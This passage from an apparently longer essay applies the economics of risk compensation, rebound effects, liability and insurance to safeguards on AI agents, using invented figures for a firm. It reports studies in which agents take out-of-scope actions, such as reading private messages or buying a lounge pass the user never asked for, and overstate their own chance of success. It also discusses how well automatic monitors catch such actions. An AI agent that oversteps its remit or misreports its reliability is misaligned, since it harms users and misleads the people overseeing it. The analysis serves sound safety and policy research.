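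Refusing to delegate also has a cost. In the example (all its figures are invented), giving the agent 900 production tasks without protection would have lost the firm an average of $180,000 a month. Once the safeguard is running, withholding those tasks from the agent would cost the firm $180,000 a month. Net value rises by $188,000, with $8,000 from safer routine tasks and $180,000 from the production tasks. In a count of harms, the production tasks appear only as nine extra harms.

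Anthropic gives no figure for the extra productivity or for the incidents that came with wider access, so outsiders can't check whether the gains outweighed the harm. It also credits better models along with safeguards, so the safeguards account for only part of the gain. Its example is unusually favourable, because when an agent takes down an internal service, most of the loss falls on the company that granted the access. The general argument doesn't depend on that example, though, because economists had already worked it out for energy use and road travel.

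### More use as evidence of benefit

A more efficient car costs less to drive, so its owner drives more and saves less fuel than engineers predicted. Economists call this the rebound effect. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) defines it as the percentage of the forecast saving that disappears because people and markets respond. If a new air conditioner should save 10 kWh a year, but its owner runs it more and uses an extra 1 kWh, the rebound is 10%. The offset fraction applies the same calculation to harm. A rebound above 100%, in which efficiency increases total energy use, is called "backfire". The economist William Stanley Jevons suggested in 1865 that this could happen in industry, but Gillingham and colleagues find little support for it in later research.

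Economists often estimate the rebound from how strongly people respond to running costs. If people use a product 0.5% more for each 1% fall in its running cost, the rebound cancels half of a small efficiency gain. For a safeguard, the counterpart of running cost is the expected harm from each task. In the Econlib piece on the Peltzman effect, the economist David Henderson calls offsetting behaviour an application of the law of demand, by which people buy more of something when its price falls. The law doesn't imply that they will spend more in total, which happens only if purchases rise by more than 1% for each 1% fall in price. For a safeguard, that means an offset fraction above 100%. Even then, few people would say that cheaper strawberries make a shopper worse off because she spends more on them in total.

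Gillingham and colleagues make the same point about welfare. The owner of the efficient air conditioner could have kept the room at the old temperature and saved the money. Since she chose more cooling, it must be worth more to her than it costs, an inference economists call revealed preference. A rebound can therefore leave society worse off only if the costs to other people, such as pollution from dirty electricity, are greater than the gain to the users. On this test, the firm's new work would do more harm than good only if it cost outsiders more than $180,000 a month, or $20,000 for each of the nine production harms, on top of the losses already in the firm's figures.

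Chan and Gillingham (2015) formally derive how the rebound effect changes welfare in *The Microeconomic Theory of the Rebound Effect and Its Welfare Implications*. According to Kennedy's (2022) summary of their result in *The Adoption of Cleaner Household Technologies*, rebound can raise or lower welfare, and an efficiency policy "should not be dismissed simply because it results in a large rebound".

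Kennedy's own model adds the cost of switching to a cleaner technology, and households that mind the pollution they cause. In this model, the technology can make people better off even when emissions rise, and a fall in emissions doesn't guarantee that they are better off. Households can also freely adopt a technology that leaves them all worse off, because none takes full account of how its emissions affect the others. Kennedy recommends prohibiting the technology in that case.

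Caring about pollution can make the rebound larger. Kennedy gives the example of someone who cycled to work and used her old, dirty car only at weekends. After buying an electric car, she may start driving to work because she feels less guilty. If delegation is similar, the engineers who increase it most after getting a safeguard may be those who worried most about harming customers. A large increase in delegation is therefore weak evidence of recklessness.

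Another of Kennedy's results limits the argument: in the model, if a government makes households adopt a technology they had turned down, and emissions then rise, welfare always falls. The households' refusal shows that they were better off without the technology, and the extra emissions hurt everyone else. Similarly, if a company makes reluctant teams use an agent with a safeguard, and harm to outsiders increases, the teams' use of the agent isn't evidence of a benefit that could offset the harm. Defaults are a milder case. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, many users received the automatic check without asking for it, and keeping a default setting is weaker evidence of benefit than actively choosing the same setting.

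### Counting mobility as well as safety

Road safety analysts have the same problem when they work out whether a measure is worth its cost. Noland (2013), in *From theory to practice in road safety policy*, describes risk compensation as trading some safety for mobility, which needn't involve reckless driving. People may travel more, or drive instead of taking public transport. They may also let a teenager drive unsupervised because the car is safer, which is similar to a manager no longer watching an agent.

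In Noland's account, a safer car lets its driver choose new combinations of safety and mobility. Noland thinks drivers most likely take some of each, whereas engineers assume they take the whole improvement as safety. A driver who takes a great deal of mobility can end up less safe than before. So an assessment of a safety measure should count the mobility gained as well as the forecast improvement in safety.

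Henderson describes the same trade in reverse. He was driving at 65 to 70 mph when his daughter, then about seven, asked to undo her seat belt to reach a book in the back. Her parents agreed, and Henderson slowed to 55 mph and watched the road more closely. The family gave up some time and some protection so that she could have her book, and an assessment of crash risk alone would leave out that benefit.

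Counting both kinds of benefit is harder than counting one because, as Noland points out, an analyst has to work out how much of the improvement people took as safety and how much as mobility. Drivers also misjudge both the danger of higher speeds and the time they save. People who delegate to agents could make both mistakes, and overestimating the time saved weakens their choice as evidence of benefit just as much as underestimating the risk does.

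Putting everything on one scale can also give results that few people would accept. Noland cites work by Ezra Hauer, who found that under existing estimates an hour of life is sometimes worth less than an hour of delay. Hauer called it absurd to treat the two as equal when spending public money. The firm can compare $300 of work with $100 of expected loss because all its losses are in money. If the harms were injuries, it would have to put a price on them, and its conclusion could depend mainly on that price.

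### What a small improvement is worth

Even if the firm accepts that the new work has value, it could misjudge the safeguard. It could subtract the added harm from the direct effect without counting the new work's benefits, or credit the safeguard with the work's full value without accounting for the risks. A short derivation shows what to count instead.

Let *q* be the number of tasks a firm delegates, *B*(*q*) their total worth, and *l* the expected loss on each. The net value is *B*(*q*) − *ql*. A firm that knows the risk and pays for all the harm will delegate its most valuable tasks first and stop when the next task's worth equals its expected loss, so that *B*′(*q*) = *l*.

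Now the safeguard improves slightly, and *l* falls by a small amount *d*. The firm saves *qd* on the tasks it already delegates. It also delegates a few tasks that were just short of being worthwhile, but these add almost nothing to net value because each is worth almost exactly its expected loss. The gain is therefore *qd*, the direct effect in dollars, even if the new tasks raise total harm. Economists call this the envelope theorem.

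Suppose the production tasks in the example differ in worth. The 900 that the firm delegates are spread evenly between $100 and $500, so they still average $300, and more tasks lie below $100 at the same spacing. If the catch rate rises from 80% to 81%, the expected loss on a production task falls from $100 to $95, which saves $4,500 a month on the existing 900. About 11 more tasks, worth between $95 and $100 each, become worth delegating. They are worth about $1,100 in total and bring expected losses of about $1,070, so they add $28 to net value. A manager who subtracted the new losses but ignored the new tasks' worth would value the improvement at about $3,430, and one who counted their worth but ignored the losses would value it at about $5,600. The improvement is worth $4,528 a month, almost all of it from the direct effect on the existing tasks.

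If a firm makes good decisions about what to delegate, it can value a minor update by testing it on the work it already delegates, without predicting how its staff will respond. It still has to predict their response to know how many harms to prepare for.

### What a large improvement is worth

The gain from a large improvement is the sum of the gains from the smaller steps that make it up. In the next table, the catch rate rises in steps for the original example, in which every production task is worth $300.

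| Catch rate (invented monthly figures) | Production tasks | Harms | Losses | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Just under 40% | 0 | 6 | $6,000 | $44,000 |
| Just over 40% | 900 | 33 | $276,000 | $44,000 |
| 60% | 900 | 22 | $184,000 | $136,000 |
| 80% | 900 | 11 | $92,000 | $228,000 |
| 95% | 900 | 2.75 | $23,000 | $297,000 |

Below a 40% catch rate, the expected loss on a production task is more than $300, so the firm delegates none. At 40%, it is $300. If the firm then delegates all 900 tasks, harms rise from 6 to 33, but net value doesn't change because each new task is worth exactly its expected loss. Each further percentage point of catch rate saves $4,500 a month on production tasks, so 40 points save $180,000. The whole gain from production tasks therefore comes from direct effects on work that the firm would have started delegating at 40%.

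The table also shows that the intended-benefit argument is weakest when a safeguard only just makes new work worthwhile, because that is when it brings the most harm and the least benefit. With a 45% catch rate, the production tasks would cause about 25 harms a month and bring a net gain of only $22,500. If the firm had overestimated the tasks' value and each was really worth $270, it would be losing money. With an 80% catch rate, it would still have a large gain despite the same mistake. Harms fall below their original level only once the catch rate passes about 82%, and losses only once it reaches about 98%.

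Most firms won't know what each new task is worth, or at what level of risk they would have started delegating it. Transport planners face a similar problem with trips that people make only because a route has improved, and they often use an approximation called the rule of a half. If an improvement makes a trip $4 cheaper, existing travellers each gain $4. Some new travellers were almost willing to go at the old price and gain nearly $4, while others needed almost the whole reduction and gain almost nothing. If new travellers are spread evenly between these extremes, they gain $2 on average.

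Official guidance in several places uses the rule. *Benefits of TBhC initiatives*, from Australia's ATAP, considers a programme that persuades some drivers to use public transport. It estimates that making public transport about $2 cheaper relative to driving would produce the same shift, and it credits people who switch with half the full benefit because some would have needed only a small change to switch. The UK Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.3 User and Provider Impacts* also covers the rule. The World Bank's *Treatment of Induced Traffic* warns that leaving out the new trips, or treating them incorrectly, can overstate or understate the benefit.

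The safeguard reduces the expected loss on a production task from $500 to $100, so the rule counts a gain of $200, half the reduction, for each new task. The total for 900 tasks is $180,000, which is exactly right only because each task is worth $300, halfway between $100 and $500. If each task were worth $150, the firm would still delegate them and the rule would still give $180,000, but the real gain would be $45,000. The rule is least reliable for large changes and entirely new services, and both conditions apply to the firm's production tasks. The World Bank suggests numerical integration instead, which means adding up the gain over many small steps, as the table does. A firm could collect the necessary data by introducing protection in stages and recording which tasks its staff begin to delegate at each stage.

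The choice of method affects what a firm would pay for a safeguard:

| How the firm values the safeguard (invented monthly figures) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the new losses | $8,000 − $90,000 | −$82,000 |
| Count only the old work | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Add the net value of the new work | $8,000 + $180,000 | $188,000 |
| Add the full worth of the new work | $8,000 + $270,000 | $278,000 |

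The safeguard is worth $188,000 a month to the firm. If the firm counted only the old work, it would pay at most $8,000 a month. If it subtracted the new losses, it would refuse the safeguard even if it were free. If it credited the full worth of the new work, it might pay $278,000 a month and end up $90,000 a month worse off than without the safeguard.

Gillingham and colleagues distinguish a free gain in efficiency, which changes nothing else about the product, from an improvement that also raises the product's price or changes how it works. Besides its price, an automatic check can cause delays and block some harmless actions, so most agent safeguards are of the second kind. A firm should subtract the resulting losses from the $188,000. The delays and blocked actions will probably also discourage some of the new delegation.

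The gain is also smaller if staff were already doing the production tasks, with the 1.5% chance of harm used earlier. Suppose each task took $80 of their time (another invented figure). Moving a task to the agent then saves that $80 and reduces expected loss by $50, so the production tasks add $117,000 to net value instead of $180,000.

### When a rational user accepts more danger

In the firm's case, harm rises but each loss is small compared with the firm's income. *Notes on risk compensation* contains a starker model, in which a well-informed user gains from a safety improvement that makes a single disaster more likely. The user chooses *C*, how ambitiously to use a system. One unit of *C* is whatever increase in use adds one unit of utility if nothing goes wrong. *S* is how much safety work has gone into the system, and the chance of avoiding disaster is e^(−*C*/*S*). Disaster has a utility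 of zero, and leaving the system unused has a utility of *k*. Expected utility is

(*C* + *k*) × e^(−*C*/*S*)

A little more *C* raises the payoff by a proportion 1/(*C* + *k*) for each unit, and lowers the chance of getting that payoff by a proportion 1/*S*. The user should stop when the two are equal, which gives *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is below *k*, the user does best to leave the system alone. The results for *k* = 1 are:

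| Safety, *S* | Best use, *C* | Chance of disaster | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 53% | 1.89 |

When *S* doubles from 2 to 4, the user raises *C* + *k* from 2 to 4, so *C* triples from 1 to 3. Use grows faster than safety, so disaster becomes more likely. Keeping *C* at 1 would have cut the chance of disaster from 39% to 22% and raised expected utility to 1.56. The user prefers *C* = 3 because it raises expected utility to 1.89, even though the chance of disaster is then 53%. Roughly half of the gain in utility comes from making the old use safer, and the rest comes from the more ambitious use.

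The value of *k* determines whether safety work raises or lowers the risk. If not using the system is as bad as disaster (*k* = 0), the chance of disaster stays at 63% however much safety improves. If not using it is worse than disaster, safety work makes disaster less likely. But if people are better off without the system than in a disaster, as they usually are, safety work draws in users who would have stayed away, and the risk goes up. The exact formula isn't essential. The essay's author tries another in reply to a comment, in which the chance of avoiding disaster is 1 − *C*²/*S*. With *k* = 0, that chance stays at two thirds for every level of safety.

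These extreme results hold only if people always gain something by using the system more ambitiously. Suppose instead that *C* can't usefully go above 3. The user reaches that limit when *S* is 4, and any further safety work reduces the risk. The chance of disaster falls from 53% when *S* is 4 to 31% when *S* is 8 and 7% when *S* is 40. According to the essay, such a sharp switch is unrealistic, and a little compensation would probably remain near the limit. Still, compensation should be only partial once people use a system almost as much as they would if it were perfectly safe.

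The essay uses this to explain why compensation seems to be stronger in NASCAR racing than in ordinary driving. Going slightly faster can win a race, so danger is holding racing drivers back from something valuable, while most other drivers would gain little from extra speed. Heroin currently causes fewer deaths than alcohol. The essay similarly predicts that if heroin became exactly as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would cause more deaths than alcohol does. The firm reaches its own limit at 900 production tasks, so its harms fall steadily after the jump at 40%.

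One commenter objects that the model requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that people are holding back a lot because of the danger, and doubts that AI developers are doing so today. If developers are already going at nearly full speed, safety work makes things safer without leading them to offset the gain by taking more risk. The author largely agrees about the present but thinks there is a good chance that restraint will grow, if AI systems come to offer enormous benefits along with large risks.

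Among people who use agents, the objection applies to someone who already runs an agent on all their work with every check switched off, because a safeguard will reduce harm without leading them to delegate anything new. It doesn't apply to the cautious firm, or to Anthropic when it ruled out giving agents access that could take down its services.

The model also shows why two people can accept the same analysis but disagree about what to do. In the essay's running example, an AI lab chooses how capable a system to deploy, and the disaster it risks is an existential catastrophe. The lab's expected utility rises from 1.21 to 1.89, but the probability of catastrophe also rises, from 39% to 53%, which is a worse result for anyone who cares only about avoiding it. For people with that goal, the essay suggests working on the safety of systems that developers were going to deploy anyway, and avoiding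 improvements that mainly make it attractive to deploy more dangerous ones. A customer who wants a safer service and doesn't benefit from the firm's new production work could reasonably ask for the same thing.

### The conditions for counting new work as a gain

The firm's $188,000 is a real gain to everyone affected, taken together, only under three conditions:

- The people who delegate know how likely harm is and how much the safeguard reduces it.
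- They bear the losses themselves. If they don't, their willingness to delegate shows only that the work is worth the part of the risk that they pay for.
- They can average the losses over many tasks, as the firm can with a $10,000 harm that happens nine times a month.

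## Correct for mistaken beliefs and for harm to others

Some of the firm's new work may do more harm than good if its staff overestimate how well the safeguard works, or if other people bear part of the harm.

### What a mistaken belief costs

Staff decide what to delegate based on what they think the catch rate is, but the firm's losses depend on the actual rate. In the example (all its figures are invented), production tasks break even at a catch rate of 40%. Suppose staff think the rate is 80% but it is really 30%. A production task then has a 3.5% chance of harm and an expected loss of $350, which is $50 more than the task is worth. The 900 production tasks lose $45,000 a month. Safer routine work saves $3,000, so the firm is $42,000 a month worse off than before it had the safeguard.

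If the true rate were 60%, the staff would still be wrong, but they would have made the same choice with the right figure. The table compares several combinations, and its last column is the difference between the firm's net value and what it could have achieved by knowing the truth.

| Believed catch rate (invented monthly figures) | True catch rate | Production tasks | Change in net value since before the safeguard | Cost of the mistake |
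|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 900 | +$188,000 | $0 |
| 80% | 60% | 900 | +$96,000 | $0 |
| 80% | 30% | 900 | −$42,000 | $45,000 |
| 30% | 80% | 0 | +$8,000 | $180,000 |

The firm loses the most here if it trusts the safeguard too little. That mistake is also the hardest to notice, because the firm would have only two harms a month and an excellent safety record. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who misjudge an AI's chance of success. It similarly finds that when workers underestimate that chance, AI improves their work in a narrower range of conditions and also worsens it in a narrower range.

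The zero in the second row depends on every production task being worth exactly $300. If the tasks' values are instead spread evenly from $100 to $500, staff who believe in the 80% rate will delegate every task worth more than $100. With a true rate of 60%, the expected loss per task is $200, so delegating the 225 tasks worth less than that is a mistake. Those tasks lose $50 each on average, or $11,250 in total. The firm could easily overlook this loss because the production work as a whole still brings in $90,000 more than it costs. The loss grows with the square of the error in the believed rate. It would be about $2,800 if the true rate were 70%, and about $70,000 if it were 30%.

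To account for this, the firm should use the catch rate people believe to predict what they will delegate, and the true rate to calculate the losses. Errors of this size are plausible. Claude Code's automatic check caught 83% of overeager actions in Anthropic's test but only 46% of out-of-scope actions in a harder test by Yang and colleagues. At a 46% catch rate, a production task would be worth only $30 more than its expected loss.

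### The lulling effect

People can also become careless about dangers that a safeguard doesn't cover. The economist W. Kip Viscusi called this a "lulling effect" in his work on child-resistant caps for medicine bottles, which US regulators required on aspirin and some other drugs from 1972. He found that the caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings, while the trend in children swallowing painkillers shifted upwards. He attributed this to parents becoming less cautious about medicines generally, including products without the caps. Parents could leave a cap off because it was hard to open, or leave a "child-proof" bottle within reach.

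*Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, by staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), gives a more favourable estimate. It found that the caps on aspirin and oral prescription medicines saved about 700 children, even after allowing for the general decline in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much of these medicines people took. Both findings could be right. The CPSC counted only deaths from these medicines, so its estimate would not include any extra poisonings from products without the caps.

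People can easily make the same mistake with an agent, because the limits of its safeguards are hard to see. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents involving coding agents, points out that a boundary may be a rule the model reads, a sandbox that might not cover a particular file location, or just a habit the user has learned from watching the agent. Someone who knows that their agent runs in a sandbox might stop checking the emails it sends, although the sandbox doesn't make those any safer. A firm that measured the catch rate only on actions inside the sandbox would miss the resulting harm.

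Overrating a safeguard doesn't always make the response to it larger, though. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, misperception can also shrink the response or leave it unchanged. The next table applies the essay's model of how ambitiously people use a risky system to a user for whom safety doubles from 2 to 4. The value of not using the system is again 1. Before safety doubled, the chance of disaster was 39% and expected utility was 1.21.

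| What the user believes safety has risen to | Chance of disaster afterwards | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (notices no change) | 22% | 1.56 |
| 4 (correct) | 53% | 1.89 |
| 8 (thinks it has quadrupled) | 83% | 1.39 |

A user who overestimates the improvement has the highest chance of disaster and the lowest utility of the three, but is still better off than before.

The effect is different if the user has always believed the system to be twice as safe as it is. The improvement then raises the chance of disaster from 78% to 83%. The chance of avoiding disaster falls by 22%, the same proportion as for a well-informed user, but the mistake makes the system far more dangerous both before and after the improvement. Before the improvement, this user's true expected utility was 0.89, less than the 1 they would have had by not using the system.

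### How well people judge their agents

Developers say they relax when they feel protected. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55% when safeguards constrained risky actions. A third said they had become less careful about requests over time. Relaxing in an isolated environment isn't a mistake if the isolation works, so these answers show only that beliefs about protection matter.

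People seem to overrate their understanding of their agents. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to talk about it at length, described partial understanding or none. The two groups contained different people, which may explain some of the gap. But 63% of survey respondents also said they sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed, which is hard to reconcile with full understanding.

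In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) could compare how much control people felt with how much protection they had. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. A second decided only on the ten that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven overreaching ones. A third began by writing standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

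The first group blocked 60% of the overreaching actions, the second 54% and the third 40%. All three groups still reported a high degree of control, with no reliable difference between the rule writers and the others. The rule writers had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules. When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action.

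Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger. The strictest rule writers choosing "never", and so seeing fewer requests, can't be the only reason, because rule writers approved 54% even if every action that the rules handled automatically counts as a refusal. But the experiment doesn't establish the cause, because the three designs differed in several ways and Yan assigned some of the rule writers after random assignment had ended.

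Experience corrects mistaken beliefs only slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. As people saw the results, they changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, warranted. They also carried beliefs over between unrelated tasks. Rating the AI ten points higher at the end of one task raised the starting estimate for the next by three to four points. This carryover resembles the parents' loss of caution with unprotected medicines, and it is more likely when an agent handles code, email and payments through the same window.

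These participants were choosing whether to accept an answer, which is less serious than giving an agent access to a live system. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* did have an agent act for them, and they trusted it least when it sent an email to a professor. But they were responding to the consequences of a mistake, not to a measured rate of mistakes. Someone can know that an email is irreversible and still misjudge how often the agent will send a bad one.

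People learn even more slowly when harm is rare. Suppose an engineer at the firm delegates 20 production tasks a month, believing the catch rate is 80% when it is really 30%. The engineer would see no harm in about half of all months. The whole firm would expect nine production harms a month but get about 31, so it would know within weeks that something was wrong, as long as engineers report their incidents to the same place.

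Asking the agent to estimate its chance of success is not a good substitute for such records. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. Prompting the agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated estimates.

People can also be wrong about the value of delegating, which affects the sum just as being wrong about the risk does. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks, and that participants used AI on 38% of the easy versions of the study's tasks, compared with a predicted 20%. If the firm's engineers behave similarly, some of the tasks they delegate won't be worth the $300 they assume. Inexperienced users sometimes underestimate the benefits instead. Some of the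 first-time users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) believed they had to give the agent a task one step at a time, so they got less from it than they could have.

The correction requires comparing the catch rate people think a safeguard has with its true rate, and none of these studies does this. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* lists as an open question whether users perceive the reliability of agents accurately. A firm could get a rough answer for its own staff in an afternoon by asking them how many of 100 harmful actions they expect the safeguard to stop, then showing them how many it stopped in a test on logged actions. If they then delegate differently, some of their earlier delegation was based on a mistaken belief.

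### Harm that falls on other people

Even a firm with perfect information will delegate too much if part of the harm falls on outsiders, such as customers whose orders disappear or people whose records the agent exposes. At an 80% catch rate, the production tasks become a net loss for the firm and outsiders combined once each harm costs outsiders more than $20,000.

Costs to outsiders also raise the catch rate at which production work is worth starting. If each production harm costs outsiders *e* dollars and the catch rate is *c*, a $300 task is worthwhile for everyone taken together only if

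5% × (1 − *c*) × ($10,000 + *e*) < $300

When *e* is zero, the required catch rate is 40%, as before. It rises to 60% when *e* is $5,000, 70% when it is $10,000 and 80% when it is $20,000. But if the firm counts only its own losses, it will start at 40% whatever *e* is. The next table shows the results for a firm whose staff believe the catch rate is 80%, assuming that routine harms affect nobody outside the firm.

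| True catch rate (invented monthly figures) | Cost to outsiders per production harm | Change for the firm | Change for outsiders | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $0 | +$188,000 | $0 | +$188,000 |
| 80% | $10,000 | +$188,000 | −$90,000 | +$98,000 |
| 60% | $10,000 | +$96,000 | −$180,000 | −$84,000 |
| 30% | $10,000 | −$42,000 | −$315,000 | −$357,000 |

The third row is the most worrying because the firm gains $96,000 a month and so has no financial reason to reconsider. In the last row, the firm is losing money and will eventually stop.

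The firm's past behaviour suggests how much of the harm it pays for. At the unprotected 5% risk, a firm that bore less than $6,000 of each production harm would have gained by delegating the work from the start. A firm that knew the risk and still did not delegate therefore probably expected to pay at least $6,000 per harm.

### Faster drivers and everyone else

*What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?* (van Benthem, 2015) found a large gap between what drivers gained and what society lost from higher US speed limits. A higher limit is not a safeguard, but it also lets people take a risk they had been kept from taking. From 1974, no US state could set a limit above 55 mph. In 1987 Congress allowed 65 mph on rural interstates but not on other, similar highways, and at the end of 1995 it returned the decision to the states. Van Benthem compared roads in California, Oregon and Washington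 where the limit rose with roads in the same state where it didn't, before and after the changes.

Raising the speed limit by 10 mph increased speeds by only 3 to 4 mph. Accidents rose by 9% to 15%, and fatal accidents by 34% to 60%. Carbon monoxide around the roads rose by 14% to 24%, and the rate of fetal deaths among people living nearby rose by 9%. The social costs were two to seven times as large as the benefits.

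Many drivers still came out ahead, because they kept all of the time they saved while other motorists and people near the road bore much of the harm. The result depends on the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. Driving faster was worthwhile for a driver who put that value at $6 million or less. For society, the higher limit was worthwhile only if the value was at most $0.9 million to $2 million, well below the usual estimates. At $4 million, for example, the higher limit would have been a net loss for society even though driving faster was worthwhile for drivers.

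The study assumes that both groups of roads would otherwise have followed the same trend. This is somewhat doubtful because one of the comparison groups in Oregon had more than four times the interstates' rate of fatal accidents before the first change. But a moderate error wouldn't close the gap between costs and benefits. Van Benthem's cost estimates are two to four times those of earlier studies, largely because they include pollution, fuel and nonfatal injuries. A firm that counted only the refunds it paid to customers would underestimate external harm for a similar reason.

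Risk compensation doesn't always increase the harm to others, though. In *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities*, Traynor (2003) presents a model in which users always respond to a safety rule with some compensating behaviour. Harm to others rises if the rule reduces the user's loss in each accident, but falls if it reduces the number of accidents. An airbag, for example, may encourage faster driving but does nothing for a pedestrian, whereas brakes that prevent a collision protect both the driver and the pedestrian.

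On this model, undo is the more worrying agent safeguard, at least when it restores the user's files but can't recall an email or return a customer's lost sale. Automatic checks and sandboxes mostly prevent harmful actions, so they should leave outsiders safer even if users respond by delegating somewhat riskier work. The firm is an exception because its safeguard let it delegate a new kind of work, which exposes customers to new harms. Traynor's reassuring result therefore seems to apply better to safeguards on work that people already delegate than to safeguards that lead them to delegate new kinds of work.

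### Cheap recovery at someone else's expense

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the consequences. Bhatia and Neuman argue that automatic recovery could create it among agent developers. An agent that is unsure what its user wants can ask or guess. If it asks too often, users get tired and approve everything, so developers have a reason to make it ask less. Once a system can release a held payment and retry a failed application in the background, a wrong guess seems to do almost no harm. Developers may then let the agent act on weaker evidence of what the user wanted. Their product interrupts people less, while others pay for the computing and infrastructure and bear the wider risks of constant rollbacks.

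Recovery is also rarely complete. In the paper's main example, a user's assistant pays a holding deposit on a rented home. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification, and a security monitor correctly stops the process. The user loses the deposit, which no automatic step can recover. The user could have negotiated or decided to hand over the data, but the monitor never offers that choice.

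Weaker checks can be an improvement, however, if mistakes become less expensive to fix. Suppose that each question costs the user $2 of attention and that one in five of the agent's doubtful actions is wrong (these figures are also invented). If a wrong action costs $15 to clean up, acting without asking costs $3 on average, so the agent should ask. If an undo function lowers the cleanup cost to $5, acting without asking costs $1 on average, so the agent should ask less often. The moral hazard arises when cleaning up still costs $15 but the developer doesn't pay for it.

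Bhatia and Neuman want each rollback to leave a permanent mark that lowers the agent's reputation score. This would give developers a reason to care about errors that users never notice, but it could also discourage rollbacks, since a developer could protect its agent's score by leaving a doubtful action in place. A lower score also doesn't compensate anyone. The moral hazard is still an unmeasured hypothesis, so a firm has no general figure for it to use in its calculations, but the firm can count its own rollbacks and work out who bore the losses.

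### Making the chooser pay

The most direct remedy is liability. If the firm had to compensate its customers in full for the $10,000 that each production harm costs them, it would count that cost along with its own and wait for a 70% catch rate before delegating production tasks. Liability wouldn't correct the firm's beliefs. If the staff still believed the catch rate was 80% when it was really 60%, they would delegate the work at an average loss of $100 a task. But the firm itself would now lose the $90,000 a month on production tasks, so it would have a strong reason to find out why.

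Liability fails if customers can't trace their loss to the agent, or if the loss is larger than the firm can pay. It is also unclear who is liable when several companies' agents work together. Bhatia and Neuman describe a case where a letting agency's agent causes a failure, but the user's own agent had issued the recovery instructions. They say the law has not settled who must carry out the remedy.

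Insurance can help with both problems if the premium reflects the risk. An insurer that knew the true catch rate was 30% would charge at least $350 to cover a production task, so the firm would stop delegating work worth $300. The premium would correct for the engineers' mistaken belief without anyone persuading them.

A flat monthly premium has the opposite effect, because an extra production task adds nothing to the firm's own expected losses. The firm therefore gains by delegating any task worth more than zero, and it has less reason to be careful. Suppose watching each production task costs $20 in staff time and lowers the chance of harm from 1% to 0.6%. That saves $40 in expected losses, so an uninsured firm would keep watching. A fully insured firm with a flat premium would stop, because the insurer gets the whole saving. Watching pays only if the firm bears more than half of each loss,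 which is why insurers often leave customers to pay part of a claim.

Insurers can also inspect a firm or cover it only if it takes certain precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines what determines how hard insurers work to reduce moral hazard. For the most advanced AI, it favors a narrow, deep insurance mandate over a broad, shallow one.

A more specific proposal is the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for payments and compensation when people hire agents. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The agent's provider doesn't receive its $2 fee until an evaluator confirms the job is done. Because the user has to hand over the $10 before anyone can check the result, an underwriter offers to insure it for 20 cents and requires the provider to put up $1 as collateral.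 If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the provider can lose its collateral and the underwriter pays the rest of the claim.

The researchers simulated 5,000 such jobs, with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter charged only its expected loss, users insured about 45% of jobs and their average losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. When it charged twice its expected loss, it stayed solvent, but users insured only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

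Under this scheme, mistaken beliefs about risk become the underwriter's problem. User losses fell most, by up to 91%, when the underwriter seriously underestimated the risk and so charged too little. Its own losses were then far larger than in the other case where it became insolvent. A real underwriter in that position would stop paying claims, and users who had delegated more because they felt protected would not be covered. Hua and colleagues therefore identify estimating risk, not the payment rules, as the main obstacle.

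The simulation can't show whether compensation makes people careless, because it draws each job's chance of failure without regard to whether the job is covered. Compensation could plausibly make people more careful or less. Collateral gives providers a reason to build careful agents, which directly addresses the developers' moral hazard, but a user who expects full reimbursement has less reason to check the agent's work or to keep valuable tasks away from it. Hua and colleagues expect users to delegate only low-stakes work when they can't limit their losses, and want the standard to remove that barrier. The standard is therefore a safeguard that can itself lead users to delegate riskier work. Like undo, it reduces the user's loss after something has gone wrong.

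The standard also compensates only the person who hired the agent, not others the agent harms. If the firm insured its production tasks this way, the underwriter would repay the firm's $10,000, but customers would still need to claim their own losses through the courts or a separate policy.

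## Treat rare and irreversible losses separately

The firm can average its losses because a $10,000 harm happens nine times a month. Suppose that each production task also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 million loss, even with the safeguard running. For instance, the agent might permanently delete the order database and its backups. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example. The expected loss on a production task rises by $500, which turns a gain of $200 into a loss of $300. With 900 of these tasks a month, the firm's average monthly net value falls from $228,000 to −$222,000.

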